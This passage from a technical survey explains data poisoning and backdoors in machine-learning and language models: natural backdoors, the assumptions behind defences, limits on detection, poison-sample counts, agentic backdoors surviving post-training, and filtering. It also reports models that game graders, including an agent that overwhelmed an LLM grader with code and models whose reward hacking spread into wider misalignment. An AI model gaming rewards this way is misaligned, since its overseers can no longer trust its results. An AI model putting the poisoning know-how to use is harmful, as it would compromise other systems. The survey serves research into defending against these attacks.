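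The tennis ball is a mild example, since a picture with a tennis ball does show a tennis ball. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report more troubling ones. They found 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 ordinary models from the internet. These are fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a wrong answer, although nobody planted them. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the single word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture produced the same wrong answer for about 94 per cent of test images.

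Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the make-up of the datasets. If a pattern happens to accompany one label in clean data, training links the two, just as it would link a planted trigger to an attacker's label. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315.

### What each kind of defence assumes

If triggers cannot in general be distinguished from ordinary features, every defence has to assume something about the data or the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by their assumptions and describe how each can fail.

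| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal activations | An attacker who knows the defence designs examples that blend in |
| The trigger has a limited size or a particular shape | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean inputs | The attacker keeps the labels correct, so the examples are also useful for training |
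| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | The task also depends on rare features, as in Feldman's argument |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on inputs with a certain feature when exactly k training examples contain it, measured so that a higher value means a better fit to the label. The strength of the feature is then

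$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or the effect of one more example. A successful attack has to take the model from ignoring the trigger to responding to it within a limited number of examples, so s must be large somewhere along the way. If a natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

To estimate strength, the team trained 100,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used the results to estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another, removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data, and trained a new model on the rest.

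The next table compares this method with three earlier ones. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on separate groups of activations, while inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on test images that contain the trigger, so a low number means the backdoor still works.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
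|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% of data | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Correct labels with adversarial changes to the images, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels without such changes, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The new method was the only one that worked well in all three cases. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight attacks the team tried.

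The method's assumption can also fail. In one test with wrong labels on 5 per cent of the data, even half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The trigger stood out only when the team trained on smaller random subsets, each with 30 per cent of the data. The method also removes a tenth of the data whether or not anyone has poisoned it. It would be impractical for a large language model, which nobody could train 100,000 times. The 2023 experiments are best read as a test of the idea on small classifiers.

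### Formal limits on detection

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) later proved a mathematical version of the argument. The detector in the proof has the complete training set, knows the exact distribution of clean data, and only has to decide whether an attacker replaced some of the examples. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

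If there are |X| possible examples, a detector with an error probability of at most α needs a training set of at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where β limits how much the clean and malicious distributions may overlap. For example, suppose clean examples come evenly from a trillion possible items, while the attacker draws from a secret tenth of those items. Each malicious example could just as well be a clean one, so only an unusual number of repeated items would reveal the attack. With β = 0.1 and an error probability of 10 per cent, the formula requires about 400,000 examples. For pictures in CIFAR-10's format, the required number has more than 3,600 digits.

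This is a worst case because the proof allows any malicious distribution that differs enough from the clean one, while a real attacker also needs the trigger to work. Pichler and colleagues stress that a detector can succeed against particular attacks. They also criticise most studies of defences for testing only models that contain a backdoor. Such tests don't measure how often the detector raises a false alarm on a clean model, and the natural backdoors suggest that false alarms could be common.

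*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a more mixed result by requiring the attacker's strategy to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is then as hard as learning. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the models are complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

### When the trainer is the attacker

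*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a cryptographic result about a different attacker, one who controls the entire training process. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan.

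One construction uses a digital signature to add a backdoor to any finished classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that a program can check without the key. The altered model changes its answer when small details of the input contain a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only send inputs to the model can't feasibly find even one input on which its answer differs from the original model's. This backdoor can also survive further gradient descent.

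Another construction withstands a full inspection of the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Checking the training examples would reveal nothing because they are all genuine. The proof covers two simple types of model, including networks with a single hidden layer.

Someone who poisons data has much less control, since the developer still chooses the algorithm, the random numbers and most of the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail their test for undetectability, because earlier work found traces of poisoned examples in models' activations. Their theorems therefore do not show that poisoned examples are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to an attacker who starts with a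 clean, trained classifier and changes its weights. It compares the altered models with a reference collection of clean ones, which need not resemble the models that ordinary training produces.

### Statistical signs of poisoning

A program can often distinguish malicious examples from benign ones by measuring their loss or gradient length. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with a probability of 0.99. A harmful request labelled "comply" has a loss of 4.6 and a slope of −0.99, while one labelled "refuse" has a loss of 0.01 and a slope of 0.01. The malicious example's gradient is about 99 times as long, so a developer who sorted the data by either measure would find it near the top.

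The request with the genuine authorisation code would also appear among the high-loss examples, along with honest labelling mistakes and some of the rare but correct examples that Feldman considers necessary for accuracy. A high loss means that the current model assigned the label a low probability, which can happen for many reasons.

The unusual loss also fades during training. Once the model has a 0.99 probability of complying with the triggered request, the loss on that example is 0.01 as well. If an attacker keeps the labels correct, as in the hat experiment, the loss may never be unusual.

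Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared the internal activations of clean and poisoned language models on texts with and without a trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They then examined the features that contributed most to the change in the model's answer.

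In a model that sorts news stories by topic, the result depended on whether the attacker had used wrong or correct labels. With wrong labels, 51 per cent of these features were active mainly when the poisoned model processed the trigger, and 18 per cent also responded to ordinary text. With correct labels, the figures were 21 per cent and 41 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues use this difference to explain why defences tend to work against only one type of attack. They tested four defences on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and measured the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. BEEAR and CRoW lowered it to about 17 and 16 per cent on average for attacks with wrong labels, but left it at around 90 per cent for those with correct labels. RepGuard left it at 92 per cent for wrong labels but lowered it to 31 per cent for correct ones.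 DeCE left it at around 60 per cent for both.

The analysis also needed a clean version of each poisoned model for comparison. A developer who only suspects that the data is poisoned usually doesn't have one. Even a clear result would show only that a feature responds strongly to a certain phrase, and a feature would also respond strongly to the authorisation code.

### Reinforcement learning rewards errors too

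In reinforcement learning, if the grader, such as a set of tests, wrongly accepts an answer, the update treats that answer as a success. Suppose one of the two successful attempts in the earlier group of eight solved the task and the other exploited a gap in the tests. Both would have the same advantage, so training would reinforce them equally.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned during training to put strings of increasingly complex code into its outputs. The code overwhelmed the language model in the grader, which then accepted wrong results. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output.

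Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when grader errors come to dominate. They call an accepted but incorrect answer a hack. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the expected reward is p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H is the probability of a hack. Training raises this sum, and the reward does not depend on how much of it comes from hacks.

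Suppose a model has three possible answers, each with its own score. The correct answer has probability 0.2, the hack, which the grader also accepts, has probability 0.3, and an answer that the grader rejects has probability 0.5. After one gradient step of size 1 on the expected reward, the probabilities are 0.23, 0.36 and 0.41. Both accepted answers become more likely, but the hack gains more because it was more likely to begin with.

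For larger models, Moya and colleagues show that the share of hacks among accepted answers, q, grows under very small steps exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and a rejected answer. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second is never negative and, for fixed gradients, it grows with q, so an increase in hacks can lead to further increases. In the three-answer model, the two terms are −1 and 2q, so the share of hacks grows once they make up more than half of the accepted answers. When answers share weights, the threshold can be lower. In one of the team's simulations, hacks started at 30 per cent of accepted answers and their share grew, while the probability of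 a correct answer rose and then fell.

In another experiment, a small language model had to replace digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

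A monitor that uses only the complete training record can't tell whether all the accepted answers were correct. The program computes every reward, gradient and weight without using the true answer, so the same training could have produced the same record if every accepted answer had been correct. Someone who knows what the task required can tell the difference by checking answers. When the team checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 per cent of the final answers were right.

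A more accurate grader also reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using one of two language models as the grader. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time. The rewards it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger grader, which agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, the two scores stayed close together, though the panel still judged 15 to 28 per cent of the newly awarded credit to be wrong.

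### Earlier good training and wider misbehaviour

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model with good habits would still learn from bad rewards. They first trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking these rules.

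In one experiment, a malicious grader rewarded harmful answers only when the request was written as a maths problem, making the format a trigger. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of these requests, up from 8 per cent. The versions trained on the constitution had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original.

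In another experiment, the tests in the training tasks had flaws that the model could exploit. On a benchmark of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The versions trained on the constitution also learned to hack. Training reinforced the rewarded behaviour in both experiments, although the faulty rewards were deliberate in one and resembled an ordinary mistake in the other.

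The earlier training did change the models' reasoning. In the versions trained on the constitution, 92 per cent of harmful answers to the maths problems came after an argument that the model's rules did not apply, for example because the weapon in question was small. In the original model, the figure was only 34 per cent.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the training tasks, much as the insecure code did in Betley and colleagues' experiments. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's real training process. Models that learned to exploit the graders went on to behave badly in unrelated tests.

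*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings, which shows that a reward for ignoring an instruction can outweigh the instruction itself.

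In another version, the models learned about the hacks from invented documents before reinforcement learning. Two Olmo models then learned to hack, while two gpt-oss models did not. The table shows misaligned behaviour in the Olmo models, with two training runs for each. The last column shows Frame Colleague, the test that accounted for most of the increase.

| Model | Average over six tests | Frame Colleague |
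|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion weights | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo, 32 billion weights | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

Golechha and colleagues also trained the same models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, as a control. The larger model was clearly more misaligned after learning to hack than after the control training. The evidence was weaker for the smaller model, because its control version had also become somewhat misaligned. When the team combined the documents with the prompt, the largest gpt-oss model learned to hack but scored as less misaligned than its controls. Hacking was easy to reproduce, but the wider misalignment varied from model to model. The differences from Anthropic's result may come from the models, the tasks or other details of training.

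## How few malicious examples suffice and how long their effect lasts

Since the update rule treats malicious examples like any others, an attacker's main problem is getting enough of them into the data. Someone who posts text on the web controls only a tiny share of a pretraining dataset, and that share shrinks as developers collect more text. Researchers used to describe attacks by their poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At that rate, attacking a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million malicious tokens, which few attackers could supply.

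In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in their experiments that an attack needed a small, nearly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data.

### 250 documents at every model size

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text for each of these eight combinations, and ran each setup with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

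The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose this backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably broken.

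With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

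The larger models also trained on more clean text, so comparing them with smaller models doesn't isolate the effect of either model size or the amount of clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution by the extra text. The runs with half and twice the usual data help to separate the two effects, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well across these runs.

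### Fine-tuning and replications

In a much wider comparison, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, they added another harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. According to a formula they fitted to these results, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

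They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80 per cent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth.

Two other papers report a similar pattern in fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 to 8 billion weights and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset, but its more complex backdoor never formed with fewer than 750.

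The number of malicious examples required therefore depends on the behaviour and the training settings. For a given behaviour and settings, it changed little with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion weights, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion, so applying their result to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

The position of the poisoned examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, spreading them evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Placing them all at the end worked if there were at least 100 and the learning rate was constant. If the rate fell towards zero, the final examples barely changed the model. With a constant rate, 20 poisoned examples had an effect at the start of fine-tuning but none at the end, even though later clean training weakens the effect of early examples. The team had no good explanation for this, but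 they suggest that clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to where the backdoor was harder to learn.

### Why clean examples may not dilute a trigger

The two-weight model shows one possible mechanism, though language models may not work this way. Suppose the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, with w₁ = −3 and w₂ = 0. It complies with a harmful request 4.7 per cent of the time, whether or not the request contains the rare word. The attacker then adds copies of example B, a harmful request that contains the word and is labelled "comply". For simplicity, assume that the rest of the training data holds w₁ at −3.

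With a learning rate of 0.1, each copy raises w₂ by 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the current probability of complying with B. This probability passes 50 per cent after 40 copies and 90 per cent after about 140.

Clean examples without the word have a zero gradient for w₂, so the number of them between copies of B makes no difference. The outcome then depends on the total number of copies rather than their share of the dataset.

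Clean examples that contain the trigger word can counteract the attack. If the data include 1,000 harmful requests with the trigger word, 250 labelled "comply" and 750 labelled "refuse", the average loss on them is lowest when the model complies 25 per cent of the time. In this simple model, the attacker therefore needs to supply a large share of the examples that contain the trigger word, however small a share of the whole dataset those examples make up.

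Several features of real training limit this argument:

Text without a rare trigger gives the trigger's embedding no gradient, but the layers that turn the embedding into behaviour process all text. Clean examples can therefore weaken a backdoor if the tangent kernel links them to the triggered prompts. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues found that training on other text did little harm to the rare memorised passages they studied. The same may hold for backdoors, but the study did not test any.

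The two-weight model also has a shared weight, w₁. If w₁ is not held at −3, each harmful request that lacks the trigger word and is labelled "refuse" lowers it, which also lowers the score of the triggered request. If compliance with triggered requests starts at 90 per cent, about 1,600 such examples would bring it down to 50 per cent.

Longer runs give weight decay more time to shrink earlier updates. If poisoned updates were equally large and spread evenly through training at the peak settings of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, about 88 per cent of their total would survive a run of 10,000 steps, 35 per cent a run of 100,000 and 4 per cent a run of a million. In practice, more would survive, because a model that has partly forgotten the backdoor has a higher loss on the next poisoned example and so learns more from it.

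With plain SGD, doubling the batch size halves each example's contribution to an update if the losses are averaged and the learning rate stays the same. A lower learning rate also shrinks each contribution, which fits the GPT-3.5 results. Developers often change both settings when they train larger models, so the number of poisoned examples needed to change a weight could differ between models even if clean data never affect that weight.

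### Poisoned examples in the same batch

Souly and colleagues studied batches in more detail with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 per cent) and how often a poisoned batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

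The total number of poisoned examples again explained most of the differences in success, but the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches. The team hypothesises that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Packing more poisoned examples into each batch means fewer such steps for the same number of examples.

Adam's normalised steps could explain this. Each batch had 1,024 examples, so about 102 were poisoned at a 10 per cent share and 512 at 50 per cent. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so if a weight receives gradients only from poisoned examples, both batches would move it about equally far. If only the number of poisoned batches mattered, the denser ones would need five times as many poisoned examples to reach the same result. In the experiment, denser batches needed slightly fewer steps but more poisoned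 examples in total, which roughly fits this explanation.

In the two-weight model trained with plain SGD, by contrast, packing the examples into one batch does not weaken the attack. Starting from w₂ = 0, ten copies of B in one summed batch raise w₂ by 0.95, while ten separate steps raise it by 0.93 because the slope shrinks with each step.

This comparison favours Adam as an explanation but does not prove it. Clean examples also contribute to the gradients and running averages of shared weights, so Adam does not fully cancel the effect of density on those weights. Gradient clipping could limit the step from an unusually surprising batch, and the curvature of a real network could make one large step less useful than several small ones. Souly and colleagues kept Pythia's optimiser settings in all these runs, so their results can't separate these explanations. They leave their hypothesis for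 further study. Repeating the runs with an optimiser that does not rescale gradients would test Adam's role directly.

The density of malicious documents within a batch probably matters little to someone who plants them on the web, because a few hundred documents scattered at random through a huge dataset would rarely share a batch.

### How clean training weakens a backdoor

After the German backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly. In a related test, they trained the model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then finished its original schedule with clean data. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last.

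The way the team mixed the poisoned and clean examples also affected how long the backdoor lasted, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In the related test, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare, while the real trigger still worked. Brief clean training could therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident.

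Training against answering in German, the behaviour that the trigger sets off, worked much faster. The team fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the success rate to below 30 per cent, and in the Pythia model a larger set lowered it almost to zero. In the two-weight model, refusals without the rare word have the same kind of effect through w₁.

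Earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist was mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining. Those that produced gibberish survived later training, but most of those that made a model comply with harmful requests did not.

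### Agents poisoned only in pretraining

A developer who controls every example used in post-training may still have to rely on web text for pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether clean post-training would remove a backdoor planted during pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1 per cent. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

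The team compared two poison designs and two triggers. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. The table shows, for the stronger design after all post-training, the percentage of prompts with the trigger on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

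| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7 | 10.5 |

With the weaker design, the 4-billion-weight model scored 3.2 per cent for the file path and 0.0 per cent for the rare string.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works gives much higher figures than testing it once. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a score of 92.7 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent of individual tries succeed. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

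The model rarely produced the malicious command straight after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-weight model with the file path rose to 92.0 per cent. The rate was 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Anyone who tested the model only before post-training would have badly underestimated the danger.

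The file path worked better than the rare string, which the two-weight model would not have predicted, since the rare string has even less competition from clean text. But the tests also differed in where the trigger appeared. The path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in background text attached to an unrelated task, so the agent may have attended to it less.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. The experiment used the same amount of clean and poisoned text for all three model sizes, so it does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

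The team also lowered the poison rate for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string, doing one run at each rate. The success rate within 32 tries was 20.0 per cent with 0.1 per cent poison, 0.8 per cent with 0.01 per cent and 1.4 per cent with 0.0005 per cent. They attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance. Even that rate amounts to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably made models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A backdoor may therefore need many more examples if it has to survive post-training and make the model produce a precise command.

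Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. They added text favouring one company over a competitor to the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the bias it had before fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent.

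The two experiments used different ranges of model size and very different behaviours. A general preference for one company over another has no trigger and appears in many ordinary answers, so clean fine-tuning may have more opportunities to change it. Together, the results do not support a general rule that larger models retain the effects of poisoning better or worse than smaller ones.

### How average quality depends on the poison rate

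A different question is how much poison harms a model's performance on ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, at various poison rates ε. They used more poison than most work on backdoors does, because they wanted to study general damage. Their results approximately followed a power law:

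$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This is surprising because a smooth model predicts an exponent of 2, for the following reason:

1. Let θ₀ be the weights that minimise the average loss on clean data. Adding poison changes the objective to (1 − ε)L_clean + εL_poison.
2. The lowest point then moves as it does in the derivation of influence functions. With g as the gradient of the poison loss at θ₀ and H as the curvature of the clean loss, it is at

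$$\theta_\varepsilon \approx \theta_0 - \varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

3. The loss on clean test text is also flat at θ₀, so a small shift in the weights does no damage to first order. The damage grows with the square of the shift, and therefore with ε².

Suppose a model has one weight w and a loss of ½(w − x)² on each value x. If every clean value is 0, every poisoned value is 10, and a fraction ε of the training values are poisoned, the average loss is lowest at w = 10ε, where the loss on clean values has risen by 50ε². Reducing the poison rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes this increase a hundred times smaller, from 0.005 to 0.00005.

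The calculation fails if the clean loss is not at its minimum, for example because training stopped early. This adds a term proportional to ε, but the powers are still whole numbers. A fractional exponent can appear only if the best weights do not depend smoothly on ε.

Halder and colleagues show that heavy-tailed data can produce such a dependence. Data are heavy-tailed if extremely large values are rare but still common enough to matter. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any one example at τ. Raising τ keeps more of the information in rare clean examples, so the error from discarding it falls as τ^(−β). It also gives poisoned examples more influence, so the error they cause grows as ετ^γ. The constants β and γ describe how quickly the two errors change with τ.

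The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, with τ proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Both are then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since the damage grows with the square of the error,

$$\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

If β and γ are both 1, the exponent is 1, and cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage only to a tenth. As large values become rarer and β grows without limit, the exponent returns to 2.

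Language-model training generally has no such cap, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time has a similar effect. Gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the loss has little curvature, and training ends before this learning is complete. Training for longer captures more of the clean information in these directions, but it also lets the poison move the weights further. The argument depends on assumptions about the curvature, for which the team offers measurements from a model with 168 million weights.

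A simpler linear model, in which each example concerns only one of many features, can be solved exactly. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison, and each feature shifts by a small amount proportional to ε. If every feature has only a few examples, most features receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the feature it concerns. For one heavy-tailed distribution, the exponent of ε is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The second case resembles a rare trigger, because the damage is concentrated where there are few clean examples to counteract it.

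### Why average quality hides the trigger

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoors hardly changed average scores on general benchmarks. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent, and the clean model scored 58.3 per cent.

Part of the reason is that the trigger rarely occurs. If one prediction in a billion follows the trigger and the backdoor raises the loss on that prediction by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00000001.

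The rest of the explanation is that planting a backdoor need not harm other answers. In the smooth model, the score of a triggered input changes by about −ε∇z · H⁻¹g, where ∇z is the gradient of that score. This change is proportional to ε, while the damage to clean performance is proportional to ε², so at low poison rates the trigger can gain influence much faster than clean performance falls.

A rare trigger can have an even larger effect, because it can break the smooth model's assumption that clean data constrain every direction in the weights. In the two-weight model, clean examples without the word give the loss no curvature along w₂, so H has no inverse. Even a tiny share of poison can eventually move w₂ a long way, and the distance depends on how many poisoned updates training makes. Clean inputs without the word don't use w₂, so the model's answers to them stay the same.

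Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive exactly how attack success and clean accuracy change with the share of poisoned examples, π, in a small classifier. To first order in π, the attack success rate rises and clean accuracy does not change. Success also depends on the trigger's strength, α, which is the size of the change it makes to the input. In a linear classifier, success depends on πα². If the classifier can learn a feature that responds to the trigger, success depends on πα⁴ when π is small and α is large. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples would then need a trigger 3.2 times as strong for the same success rate, compared with 10 times in the linear case.

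On simulated data that matched the statistics of handwritten digits, an attack that poisoned 1 per cent of one class succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the learned feature and 15 per cent of the time without it. In a similar model in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a higher poison rate strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues observed. The result explains why clean accuracy can remain stable, but Seddik and Seddik do not derive a constant number. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows, the poisoned fraction π falls, and their formula then requires a stronger trigger. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same kind of trigger at every dataset size. The two-weight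 model does predict a constant number, but only if clean examples do not change the trigger's weights and the training settings stay the same.

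## What developers add so that examples are treated differently

A backdoor example and an honest example with the same input and label produce the same gradient, so to treat them differently, a developer has to supply information that the update rule lacks. For the request with the rare word, this could be a record that the example came from the security company's own files. Developers can use this information to decide which examples enter training, change an example's loss or prompt, limit its gradient, or choose which weights it can change.

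### Records, duplicates and filters

**Provenance checks** record where each file came from and often include a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers can use the record of origin to tell the trigger from the authorisation code even when the two examples are identical. They can use the hash to confirm that a file has not changed since they approved it, but not that the approved file was safe. For text from the web, the record may contain little more than an address, which gives almost no information about the author.

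**Deduplication** removes repeated text without requiring any judgement about intent. It limits memorisation, since models store much more about examples they see often. It also stops an attacker from gaining influence by posting one document hundreds of times, though the attacker can get around this by wording each document differently.

**Filtering** adds a judgement about content. In O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the unwanted content was biology text related to biological weapons. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without this text. Their full filter had two stages:

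1. A program searched each document for terms from a list. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled documents, judged the rest.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document the word list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the total. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions with the alternative answers hidden.

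O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not undo the effect of filtering, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. This makes sense because circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the weights already hold, while a model trained on filtered text never acquired it.

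Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when a passage containing the answer came before each question. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together.

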